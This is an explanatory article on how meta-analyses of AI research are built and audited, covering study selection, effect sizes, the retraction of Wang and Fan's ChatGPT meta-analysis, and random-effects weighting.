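If Vaccaro and colleagues had included only experiments with feedback, they would probably have concluded that combinations are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than their best member. But the evidence that feedback itself makes the difference is weak. The model's estimate of the gap between experiments with and without feedback is 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't.

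The evidence is stronger where the AI also explained its advice. The estimated gap there is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and the data favour a role for feedback by 21 to 1. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. According to the abstract, feedback with explanations "was associated with positive synergy", but that estimate of +0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. The clearest result in the table is that people who got explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

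Berger and colleagues call the overall evidence tentative. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, and the ten papers with feedback may have used easier tasks or better AI systems. Adding the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, did not change the direction of the effects, but that check can't cover unrecorded characteristics.

The reanalysis may also understate the benefit, because most papers averaged performance over all cases, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything. In the three experiments with published case-by-case results, people moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

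The search may have contributed to the shortage of feedback studies. Berger and colleagues recommend wider search terms and earlier dates to include research on human factors (how people work with machines) and on judgement and decision-making. Nobody has yet shown that adding those fields would change the average.

### Repeating a review of persuasion

If study selection is reproducible, another team asking the same question should find roughly the same studies. Research on whether AI is more persuasive than humans provides a test. Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 for papers with a word such as "persuasion" or "persuasive" in the title. They screened 112 records and kept seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled estimate was g = 0.02, no detectable difference between language models and humans. The newest models in the pool were Claude 3.5 Sonnet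 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result has little bearing on later models.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (*AUTOSYNTHESIS*, 2026) gave a similar question to a system of AI agents that searches for and screens papers, then extracts and pools their numbers.

| | Hölbling and colleagues | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | human persuaders | human-written or other non-AI messages |
| Publication dates | after December 2022, to 22 May 2025 | no limits |
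| Records screened | 112 | 28 |
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled estimate | 0.02 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

Five studies appear in both reviews. AutoSynthesis missed two studies from the earlier review because its search did not find one and it could not get the full text of the other. It also added three studies. One had appeared after the earlier review's cut-off date, and another was on a site that the earlier review had not searched. The third measured whether people preferred AI-written messages, not whether the messages persuaded them. The earlier review's lead author judged this study irrelevant, and Taherinezhad and colleagues count its inclusion as a mistake by the system.

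They describe the two pooled estimates as similar because the difference between them, 0.123, is less than a tolerance of 0.20 taken from earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is so wide here that any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would count as agreeing with the original estimate of 0.02, whether it clearly favored humans or clearly favored AI. The confidence intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093, and only the one from AutoSynthesis excludes zero. A journalist could fairly write "AI no more persuasive than people" about the original review and "AI more persuasive" about the AutoSynthesis one.

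Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to which studies each review found and included. That is plausible, since two or three studies are a large share of a pool of seven or eight. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because a non-AI control message need not come from someone trying hard to persuade, and a weak message is easier to beat. Data extraction probably contributed too. The seven effect sizes that the researchers could match between the reviews had a correlation of 0.69, where perfect agreement would give 1.

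The comparison isn't fully independent either, because Maier and Feuerriegel worked on both papers. It is still a useful audit because it gives a reason for each study that appears in only one pool. It also shows how many papers the requirement for usable statistics can remove, since AutoSynthesis classified 19 papers as eligible from their full text but could use only 8.

Its screening errors are similar to those reported elsewhere. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI-assisted screening keeps 88% to 96% of the eligible papers and rejects 44% to 81% of the ineligible ones. In a search with 1,000 records, of which 20 are eligible, such a tool would lose one or two eligible papers and leave about 190 to 550 ineligible ones for a person to reject. Losing one or two papers could change the conclusion of a review of seven, though it would hardly affect a review of 400.

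### Old models in new papers

A recent paper may test an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a catch-all category for other fields. They first posted their audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. From 112,303 candidate papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model and reported a number. For 12,668 of these, they could compute a gap in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap is the score of the best publicly available model at the time of testing, minus the score of the best model in the paper.

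The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available at the time. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication (3.75 to 4.45), because the best models improved faster than researchers switched to new ones.

To compute the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed the date of each test, but only 18% of the papers they could read in full included one. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. An earlier date makes the gap smaller because fewer strong models were available for comparison.

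| Assumption | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Test 180 days before publication (main result) | 10.45 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give the date of the test | 3.52 |
| Version of plain "ChatGPT" inferred from the date | 9.01 |

The last row covers papers that name the model only as "ChatGPT". The main analysis treats them as tests of GPT-3.5, though some may have tested a newer model.

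The gap is positive under every assumption and on two other scales of model ability, but its size is much less certain. In the 746 papers that give a date and have a scored model, the median gap is about a third of the headline figure and less than half the distance between the two Claude models. Those papers are not a random sample. Medical researchers give the date far more often than coding researchers do, and people who report dates may also be more careful about which model they test. Still, these are the only papers that require no guess about the date. The claim that academic tests lag behind the best models is therefore well supported, but the estimate of "almost one generation" depends heavily on the 180-day assumption.

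A secondary result is even more sensitive to an eligibility rule. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, and counted only pairs released within 90 days of each other. The median shortfall in 4,014 papers was 12.63 points. In 2,588 of them the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the dataset are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days. Correcting the date excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis' index, the median shortfall is zero. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all of this and say that their checks are not a specification curve, which would show the results of every defensible combination of choices.

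Old models are a bigger problem when papers generalize beyond the model they tested. After correcting for errors by the AI system that read the abstracts, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI in general. A meta-analyst who pools such papers can easily draw equally general conclusions, although the pooled estimate describes an average of models from several years. At least some of those models were behind the best available when researchers tested them, and all are older by the time anyone reads the result.

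Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to have tested models further behind the best, but they found no such pattern (estimated difference −0.29 points, interval −0.79 to 0.20). This result doesn't support dismissing negative findings as out of date. They did not rerun any experiments with newer models, however, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. A stronger model might get a diagnosis right where an older one failed, but it would not necessarily help a doctor who ignores good advice.

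### Strict and loose rules

Hölbling and colleagues set strict inclusion rules to isolate the model's persuasive power from the design of the software around it. Each study had to compare the model directly with humans and use separate groups of participants. These rules make the comparison easier to interpret, but they left only seven studies, too few to explain why results differed.

Hölbling and colleagues entered the model, the topic and the form of the conversation into one analysis, and these seemed to explain 82% of the variation between results. But the analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve effect sizes, and they warn that it may be overfitted (fitted to chance patterns in the data). It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, the reverse of the simple comparison. Small classification errors matter more when there are few experiments. Their preprint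 lists seven experiments with single messages and five with conversations, but its test of the difference between the two formats uses eight and four.

Even under strict rules, the pool still mixes different kinds of studies, including short vaccination messages by GPT-3 and long political conversations with Claude. Chance does not explain about three-quarters of the variation between results. An average of such studies can hide opposite effects. Suppose that AI is less persuasive than people in single messages (−0.10) and more persuasive in conversation (+0.20). Seven experiments of the first kind and five of the second would average +0.025, close to the published result, although AI and people would differ in every experiment. These effects are hypothetical, but the published average is consistent with them.

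Looser rules give reviewers more studies and a better chance of detecting such differences, provided they analyse the groups separately. Pooling all the studies brings back the problem on a larger scale. AutoSynthesis accepted a wider range of control messages, and the share of variation beyond chance rose from 76% to 88%.

A reviewer can avoid some of this trade-off by including a broad set of studies, recording how they differ, and also reporting results under narrower inclusion rules. Berger and colleagues could test the effect of feedback only because the original meta-analysis had published its data. The method fails when papers leave out the relevant details. For example, a reviewer might want only tests of recent models with reasoning mode on, a setting in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Only 21% of the relevant papers in *Frontier Lag* report whether it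 was on, even in the full text.

How strict the inclusion rules should be depends on the decision the combined result will inform. A health agency that wants to use a chatbot to encourage vaccination can learn more from two good experiments on health conversations with a current model than from twenty on anything called persuasion. Someone who claims that AI is more persuasive than people in general needs all twenty, and most of them must find an effect in the same direction. In both cases, reviewers should publish a list of rejected studies with a reason for each, so that an auditor can add a study back and see whether the result changes.

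## Turning outcomes into effect sizes

After choosing which studies to include, reviewers have to put the results on a common scale. The meta-analyses of human–AI combinations, AI persuasion and ChatGPT in education all use Hedges' g for this. Because g is a difference divided by a standard deviation, using the wrong standard deviation can make the effect size several times too large.

### The formula

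For a study that compares a group using AI with a control group,

g = J · (M₁ − M₀) / S

where M₁ is the mean score with AI, M₀ is the mean score of the control group, and S is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spreads of the two groups:

S = √( [(n₁ − 1)·s₁² + (n₀ − 1)·s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) )

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of participants, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their scores. J is the correction for small samples:

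J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₀) − 9]

Without J, the formula slightly overstates the effect on average, because a standard deviation estimated from a few people is unreliable. The correction reduces the effect size by less than 2% with 25 people per group, about 4% with 10, and about 10% with 5. J corrects only this bias. A trial with ten students per group can still have a poor control group or a lucky result.

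Suppose students with a chatbot score 10 points higher than students without one. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, g is 1.0 before the correction. If the standard deviation is 25, the same 10-point difference gives a g of 0.4.

The standard deviation depends partly on who takes the test. At a university that admits only applicants with top grades, scores vary little, so a 10-point gain gives a larger effect size than it would in a mixed-ability school. A tool therefore looks more effective when the students tested are similar to each other. Random error in the test makes the tool look less effective, because it increases the standard deviation. If students' real knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 and a short quiz adds random error of the same size, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 14, and g for a 10-point gain will drop from 1.0 to 0.7.

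AI may also change the spread of scores. Suppose it mostly helps weaker students, so that the standard deviation is 20 in the control group and 10 in the AI group. The pooled standard deviation is about 15.8, and a 10-point gain gives a g of 0.63. Some analysts would instead divide by the control group's standard deviation, because the tool has not affected it, and would get 0.5. Either choice is defensible if the reviewers use it for every study and report it.

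### Dividing by the wrong spread

Some papers report a standard error beside each mean, or draw error bars without explaining them. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. With 25 people per group, it is a fifth of the standard deviation, so a reviewer who mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation gets a g that is five times too large. In the example with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 5, and g comes out as 2.0 instead of 0.4. The error grows with group size, and with 100 people per group g would be ten times too large.

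With raw differences, the same mistake only makes the study look more precise than it is. An inflated g can still distort the average across studies. If twenty equally weighted studies each have a g of 0.4 and a reviewer enters one of them as 2.0, the mean rises to 0.48.

An auditor can often catch the mistake from the t statistic, which is the difference between the means divided by its standard error. With n people in each group, t multiplied by √(2/n) gives g before the correction. In the example, t is 1.41, which is not statistically significant, and g is 1.41 × 0.283 = 0.4. A g of 2.0 would require a t of about 7. If a paper reports no significant difference and a meta-analysis lists its effect as 2.0, the listed effect is probably a copying error.

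When a study tests students before and after a course, it makes sense to compare the two groups' gains, since one group may have started ahead. But gains often vary less than scores, because students who start high tend to finish high, so dividing by the standard deviation of the gains often gives a larger g than dividing by that of the scores. If the standard deviation of scores is the same at both tests and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the gains is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the scores. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 63% as large, which makes g about 58% larger.

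| Correlation between first and final test | g standardised by scores | g standardised by gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The last column validly measures how large the extra gain is compared with the usual variation in gains. But it is a mistake to average it with effects from other studies that use the spread of scores. Two studies in which the tool helped equally would then appear to have different effects, and the pooled estimate would depend on how many studies of each kind the reviewers happened to find.

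A cruder error is to ignore the control group. Suppose the ChatGPT group rises from 50 to 65 points and the control group from 50 to 55, with a standard deviation of 25. The difference in gains is 10 points, an effect size of 0.4. The ChatGPT group's gain alone is 15 points, or 0.6, but that includes what students would have learned without the chatbot.

A reviewer can also correctly copy a number that is wrong in the paper. Two automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the reported test statistics, and GRIM tests whether a reported mean is possible given the number of participants, when answers are whole numbers. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes a small pilot outside AI research in which removing four studies with such inconsistencies from a meta-analysis raised the pooled g from 0.22 to 0.55, mainly because three of the four had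 found negative effects. The new estimate may not be closer to the truth. An inconsistent p-value may be a typing error in a paper whose means are correct, in which case dropping the paper discards a good result.

### Percentages, odds and times

In many evaluations, each attempt has only two possible outcomes, such as a right or wrong diagnosis. Analysts can compare two success rates by subtracting one from the other, which gives a risk difference, or by dividing one by the other, which gives a risk ratio. They can also divide one group's odds (successes divided by failures) by the other's, which gives an odds ratio. The table applies these measures to two invented cases in which AI raises the success rate.

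| Measure | From 60% to 90% | From 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 30 points | 1 point |
| Risk ratio for success | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Risk ratio for failure | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Odds ratio | 6.0 | 2.02 |

The first tool has the larger effect by every measure except the risk ratio for success. The second tool doubles the success rate, but this changes the outcome for only one person in a hundred. The risk ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. The first tool increases successes by half and cuts failures by three-quarters, so someone promoting it could choose the more impressive figure.

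Odds ratios are most misleading when success is common, because readers take them for risk ratios. If 90% of people with a tool succeed and 60% of the control group do, the odds ratio is 6, but people with the tool are only 1.5 times as likely to succeed. For rare outcomes the two ratios are nearly the same. If nobody in the control group succeeds, which can happen in a small trial of a hard laboratory task, both ratios are undefined without an adjustment, and the choice of adjustment can determine the result.

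A risk difference is the easiest of these to understand, but it transfers badly to groups with a different starting rate. For example, people who already succeed 90% of the time can't gain 30 percentage points. In *What are we modeling?*, Pustejovsky (2025) tested this on trials from a Cochrane review of nicotine replacement therapy, which measured whether people had quit smoking at least six months later. The pooled risk difference was 0.06, the risk ratio 1.57 and the odds ratio 1.75. All three fit a quit rate that rises from about 10% to 16%. The risk ratio calculated from the people who kept smoking, rather than those who quit, was only 1.07.

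Pustejovsky then left out each trial in turn and checked how well the others predicted its results. The odds ratio predicted best, the risk ratio almost as well, and the risk difference much worse. That is a good reason to pool these trials on a ratio scale, but a smoker deciding whether to buy patches still needs the result in percentage points. Reviewers can report both a ratio and a percentage-point difference by pooling the ratios and then applying the pooled ratio to a stated starting rate.

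Some reviews have to combine pass-or-fail results with test scores. A common conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, about 0.55. An odds ratio of 6 becomes 0.99. Forgetting the logarithm gives 3.3, which is large enough that an auditor should notice the error. The conversion assumes that passing means reaching a certain point on a smooth scale of ability. That is reasonable for an exam with a pass mark, but harder to defend for a task where passing depends only on knowing a trick.

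For completion times, analysts can take the logarithm of the ratio of the two times. A fall from 60 minutes to 45 gives ln(0.75) = −0.29, and a rise from 45 to 60 gives +0.29, so savings and losses by the same factor cancel out. If analysts used raw differences, a few long tasks would dominate the result. If they used g, one person taking ten hours could inflate the standard deviation and make g very small.

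The log ratio has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how long the tasks are. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour job to half an hour and lengthens a ten-hour job to twelve. The average log ratio is −0.26, equivalent to a 23% saving, but the total time rises from 11 hours to 12.5. An employer who pays by the hour cares about the total, while a researcher who wants to know how AI affects a typical task may prefer the log ratio.

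### Which outcome to enter

One classroom experiment can measure essay grades, exam scores and students' confidence. A reviewer who picks the most favourable result will find an effect even where there is none. With 25 students per group and three outcomes whose true effects are all zero, the largest estimated effect size will average about 0.24 if the random errors are unrelated, and about 0.17 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Reviewers can prevent this by ranking the outcomes in order of preference before they see the results. Brini and Leung recommend registering such rules publicly in advance, so that readers can see whether reviewers later depart from them.

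A rule for choosing outcome measures can still favour a bad one, even if the rule was made in advance. Education research on AI relies heavily on tests written by the experimenters. The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examines the studies behind two recent meta-analyses. Only 12% of those studies used standardised achievement tests, and 10% used real-life outcomes such as course grades. The commentary also warns about tests that match the intervention too closely.

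An invented example shows how large that problem can be. A chatbot drills students on ten vocabulary words. They later know seven on average, while the control group knows four, and the standard deviation is two words. That gives a g of 1.5. On a 100-word test that includes the same ten, the standard deviation might be 15 words, so the same three-word difference gives a g of 0.2. The students know the same words in both cases, but a head teacher who hears of an effect size of 1.5 will expect much more than three extra words.

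Tests taken with the AI still available measure how well students work with the tool, while unaided tests measure what they learned. Suppose students who practised with ChatGPT score 80 with its help and 62 without it, while the control group scores 65 without help. With a standard deviation of 20, the effect is +0.75 on the aided test and −0.15 on the unaided one. A review that averages these two effects would report +0.30, which is not a valid estimate of either outcome.

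Lawson and colleagues argue that calling the outcome "performance" instead of "learning" does not justify using an aided test. They note that Deng and colleagues, who labelled their outcome "academic performance", ask in their title about student learning, and that Wang and Fan, who labelled theirs "learning performance", recommend ChatGPT "to support student learning". They compare the aided tests to open-book exams, where higher scores are unsurprising and a teacher learns little from them about what students have retained.

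Self-reports carry a different risk, because students who have just spent a month with a new tool know which group they were in and may rate their progress according to their enthusiasm for the tool. Lawson and colleagues coded 46 comparisons from Wang and Fan's pool, and ten of them had no direct measure of learning. Self-reports didn't necessarily inflate the 0.867, because Wang and Fan pooled students' perceptions separately and found a smaller effect (0.456). The eight comparisons in which students used ChatGPT on the final test are a more direct reason to doubt the larger figure.

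Reviewers can avoid much of this by estimating each kind of outcome separately. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) does so for programming. Its estimate for learning stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 when the analysis left out one study at a time. An estimate that combined learning with how quickly people finish programs with AI would not have shown that the effect on learning was so small.

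### The rise and retraction of Wang and Fan

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications of ChatGPT's effects on students. It covered 51 studies published between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and February 2025. They reported an effect size of 0.867 for learning performance and about 0.46 for both students' perceptions and higher-order thinking. If scores are normally distributed, an effect size of 0.867 means that the average student using ChatGPT scored higher than about 81% of the control group.

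Wang and Fan's paper, which suggested that governments could adopt policies to promote ChatGPT in education, was widely read. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, recalled in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) that people had opened it almost 400,000 times within a month. The count later reached 492,000, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports more than 500 citations, 262 of them in Springer Nature's own journals.

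Among the early critics, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the studies, and that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each group, the confidence interval around an effect of this size extends about half a standard deviation on either side. Chance can easily produce very large effects in individual studies this small, though small studies don't push an average upwards by themselves.

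Tuomi also told 404 Media that studies done within weeks of ChatGPT's release were unlikely to be good, and Williamson doubted that dozens of high-quality studies could have been finished and published in two and a half years. These doubts are a reason to check the studies, but they don't refute them. A class can complete a six-week experiment in one term, and some journals publish within months. The stronger objections are to how Wang and Fan used the studies.

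Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025), of the Arctic University of Norway, made those objections in detail in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*. They reported many data extraction errors, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. After corresponding about the problems for two weeks without resolving them, they asked the journal to consider retraction.

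Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) lists Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's main findings. Wang and Fan's paper gave inconsistent numbers of included studies and did not weight the studies properly. It mislabelled several studies and included a retracted one. Some of the other studies were very small or had implausibly large effects. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's most damaging conclusion, drawn from Wang and Fan's own forest plot (a chart of each study's effect and the pooled result), was that the headline effect on learning performance should have been about 0.5.

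That discrepancy is a different kind of problem from a dispute about control groups, because a reader could accept every study and every effect size on the chart and still have no reason to believe the pooled effect of 0.867. An effect of 0.5 would put the average student with ChatGPT above about 69% of the control group instead of 81%. Most educators would still call that a large benefit, but correcting the arithmetic does not fix the problems in the underlying studies.

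Lawson and colleagues found more problems with the pool when they collected the original papers. One paper duplicated another in the pool, so the same students were counted twice. Another had been retracted, a third did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and a fourth was a meta-analysis. Wang and Fan's own rules should have excluded the last two, since they ruled out papers that were not experiments or quasi-experiments and papers without a control group. Including the retracted paper is more excusable if it was retracted after Wang and Fan had finished their search. In two other studies, students never used ChatGPT themselves, and somebody else used it to prepare their materials.

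The four ineligible papers probably explain little of the gap between 0.5 and 0.867. If all 51 papers counted equally and the other 47 averaged 0.5, those four would need an average effect above 5 to raise the mean to 0.867. Effects that large are almost unheard of in education. The four papers matter more as evidence of how carefully Wang and Fan read the papers they pooled, because a reviewer who has looked at a paper's methods section should notice that it is a meta-analysis.

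The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026, nearly a year after publication, because of "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to the retraction note quoted by 404 Media. The editor wrote that these issues "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis". Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence about the retraction, so there is no public defence of the 0.867 figure.

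The note lists no specific errors. Plagiarism Today reports that Springer Nature confirmed that Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's critique played a role, so their list is the best available guide to the journal's reasons. But the journal has not stated which of their points it accepted, or what a corrected analysis would have found. Researchers who cited the 0.867 in hundreds of papers know that they should stop citing it, but not whether 0.5 would be a safe replacement.

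### The evidence after the retraction

The retraction withdraws the estimate of 0.867, but it does not show that ChatGPT has no effect on learning or that it does harm, and the journal claimed neither. The pooled studies are still in the literature, except for the one that had been retracted. Thirty-one of the 51 papers are also in the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, so anyone who replaces 0.867 with its estimate of 0.70 is relying on much of the same evidence.

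Lawson and colleagues coded comparisons from Wang and Fan's pool, and in 28 of them students took a direct test of learning without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18 and the control group in one. Six showed no significant difference, and three had mixed or unusable results. If ChatGPT made no difference and the studies were a fair sample of well-run experiments, we would expect about one of the 28 comparisons to significantly favor ChatGPT by chance.

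Something other than chance therefore produced most of the 18 wins. ChatGPT may have helped students learn. The ChatGPT groups may also have had better teaching or more practice, as the mismatched conditions in many of these studies suggest. Or experiments with disappointing results may have stayed unpublished, a concern raised in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. All three explanations could be true at once, and the retraction does not help determine which are.

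Large estimates continue to appear. Pedro (2026), in *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?*, describes a newer meta-analysis of 48 controlled studies with 5,196 participants that estimates the effect of generative AI on language learning at 0.76. He urges readers to consider the quality of the studies and not just the positive effect. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws across the wider literature on AI in education. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools, acknowledged that there were few large studies of generative AI and learning, and no long-term data.

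The language estimate is at least three times the highest figure in the leave-one-out range for learning to program. Chatbots may teach languages better than programming, since conversation is much of what a language learner needs to practise. The language studies may also have used narrower tests, or tests that students took with AI available. An auditor could check these explanations by sorting both collections by type of test and comparing only the effects from exams taken without AI.

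## Weighting, pooling and missing studies

Once every study has an effect size, reviewers have to average them. A plain mean would count a trial with 20 students as much as one with 2,000, so meta-analysts give more weight to studies with more precise estimates.

### How much each study counts

A study's precision depends on its sampling variance v, which is the square of the standard error of its effect size. For Hedges' g in a trial with two separate groups,

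v ≈ (n₁ + n₀) / (n₁n₀) + g² / [2(n₁ + n₀)]

Inverse-variance weighting gives study i, with effect size yᵢ, a weight of wᵢ = 1/vᵢ. The pooled estimate and its standard error are

μ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ and SE = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

For an effect of 0.4, the sampling variance v is about 0.082 with 25 people per group and 0.020 with 100, so the larger trial gets four times the weight.

These weights are the best choice if every study estimates the same true effect. Studies of AI rarely do, since they test different models on different people and tasks. A random-effects model therefore treats each result as a sum:

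yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the difference between study i's true effect and that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The between-study spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the uᵢ, and each study's weight becomes 1/(vᵢ + τ²). With τ at 0.6, the trial with 100 people per group gets only 16% more weight than the trial with 25.

Small studies therefore have much more influence in a random-effects model. That is reasonable if each one is a fair test of a different setting. But if the small studies also tend to have inflated effects, the model raises the pooled estimate. An auditor can recompute the average with the plain weights, and a large drop is a reason to examine the small studies more closely.

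### Several effects from one study

The formulas also assume that the effects are independent. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* that 57% of the meta-analyses they examined had more than one estimate per study, as did 69% of those in education. A reviewer who enters ten test scores from the same 50 students as ten separate studies counts those students ten times.

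A three-level model splits the variation in true effects into two parts. For effect i in study j,

yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The term aⱼ shifts all the effects from one study together, while bᵢⱼ lets them differ from each other. Suppose aⱼ has a standard deviation of 0.5, bᵢⱼ has one of 0.2, and each effect has a sampling variance of 0.08. The variance is then 0.37 for a study with one effect and 0.262 for the average of a study with ten. The study with ten effects gets only about 1.4 times the weight of the study with one, because all ten share the same aⱼ and averaging them doesn't reduce its variance.

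The basic version of this model still treats the sampling errors as independent, even when the same students produced all ten scores. Analysts can add the correlations between the errors if they know them. They can also use cluster-robust standard errors, which treat each study as one unit. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part I* (2025) demonstrates both in a free statistics program.

### The average and the next study

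Suppose a large meta-analysis finds a mean effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and the between-study spread is 0.6. The 95% confidence interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.40 to 0.60

That looks like strong evidence that the tool helps, and it is strong evidence that the tool helps on average. A school that wants to know what the tool would do in its own classrooms needs a prediction interval, which also includes the spread:

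0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.6² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.68 to 1.68

If the true effects follow a normal curve, about a fifth of them are negative. More studies would barely change that share. Four times as many would narrow the confidence interval to 0.45–0.55, but the prediction interval would stay the same to two decimal places.

I², the most commonly reported measure of heterogeneity, is the percentage of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain. It rises when the studies get larger even if their true effects are no further apart, so it doesn't measure how widely those effects vary. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, I² is 99% for programmers' productivity and 86% for learning, yet the estimated spread of true effects is slightly smaller for productivity (0.47 against 0.50).

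### One correlation with two intervals

With few studies, even the confidence interval for the mean depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on an objective test. The pooled correlation was .055.

The conventional interval, which uses the multiplier 1.96, runs from .018 to .092 and excludes zero. Verí's main analysis used the Hartung–Knapp method, and its interval, −.047 to .156, includes zero. This method replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, which is 4.30 for three studies, and rescales the standard error according to how much the results vary between studies. Here the rescaling increases the standard error by 24%, and the two changes together make the interval about 2.7 times as wide.

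The Hartung–Knapp interval is the more credible of the two. The multiplier 1.96 is right only if the analyst knows the between-study spread, and three studies can barely estimate it. Two standard formulas for τ² gave zero and 0.0033 from the same data, which changes both the weights and the pooled correlation:

| Participants | Correlation | Weight if τ² = 0 | Weight if τ² = 0.0033 |
|---|---|---|---|
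| 120 | .21 | 4% | 16% |
| 514 | .04 | 19% | 35% |
| 2,131 | .05 | 77% | 49% |
| Pooled | | .055 | .072 |

The largest study's paper reports a correlation of .05 with p = .11, but with 2,131 people p would be about .02. A p-value of .11 would fit a sample of roughly 1,000, so perhaps only half of the participants contributed to that correlation. In that case the study should have about 62% of the weight instead of 77%. Verí points out the discrepancy and reports the result without this study, but the remaining two studies give a Hartung–Knapp interval of −.747 to .828, which is too wide to rule out much.

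Verí's prediction interval, −.027 to .136, is narrower than the Hartung–Knapp interval for the mean. This is not a sensible forecast, because the result of a new study can't be more predictable than the average. The interval is so narrow because the main analysis estimated the between-study variance (τ²) as zero, so the formula adds no width for differences between studies. Verí warns against relying on the prediction interval for new populations.

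The choice of interval determines whether a reader can conclude that people's self-ratings and test scores are related at all, but it has less effect on the practical advice. A correlation of .055 means that self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores, and even .156 would mean only 2.4%. An employer who wants to know which employees understand AI should therefore test them rather than rely on their self-ratings.

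Verí also tried adding a study of 288 teachers, which reported 12 correlations between parts of a questionnaire and parts of a test. Entering these as 12 independent results would have counted the 288 teachers as about 3,400, so Verí averaged them into one correlation and assumed that the 12 carried no more information than one. The pooled correlation rose to .079, but its interval still included zero (−.025 to .181).

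### Leaving out one study at a time

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* pooled 16 effects from 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found a mean effect of g = 0.33, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58. The methods section describes such intervals as "the expected range of true effects", but they only show the uncertainty of the mean. The paper doesn't report a prediction interval, which would estimate that range. Its figures imply a prediction interval of about −0.7 to 1.4, with a negative true effect in roughly a quarter of settings.

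In the paper's leave-one-out check, the productivity estimate stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 and remained statistically significant every time, so the average gain did not depend on any single study. Removing either of two unusually influential laboratory experiments lowered the estimate more than removing any other study did.

Because the check removes only one study at a time, it can understate the combined influence of two outliers in the same direction. If all 16 effects had equal weight and removing either outlier alone lowered the estimate to 0.24, removing both would lower it to about 0.14. This is a rough figure, but an auditor with the data could calculate it exactly in minutes.

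When the studies were sorted by setting, the estimate was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory estimate was significantly different from zero. Setting accounted for about 36% of the heterogeneity. A company that uses the overall estimate of 0.33 to predict the effect on its own programmers is therefore relying partly on results from short, tidy laboratory tasks. The estimate for companies is also uncertain, because it comes from only three studies.

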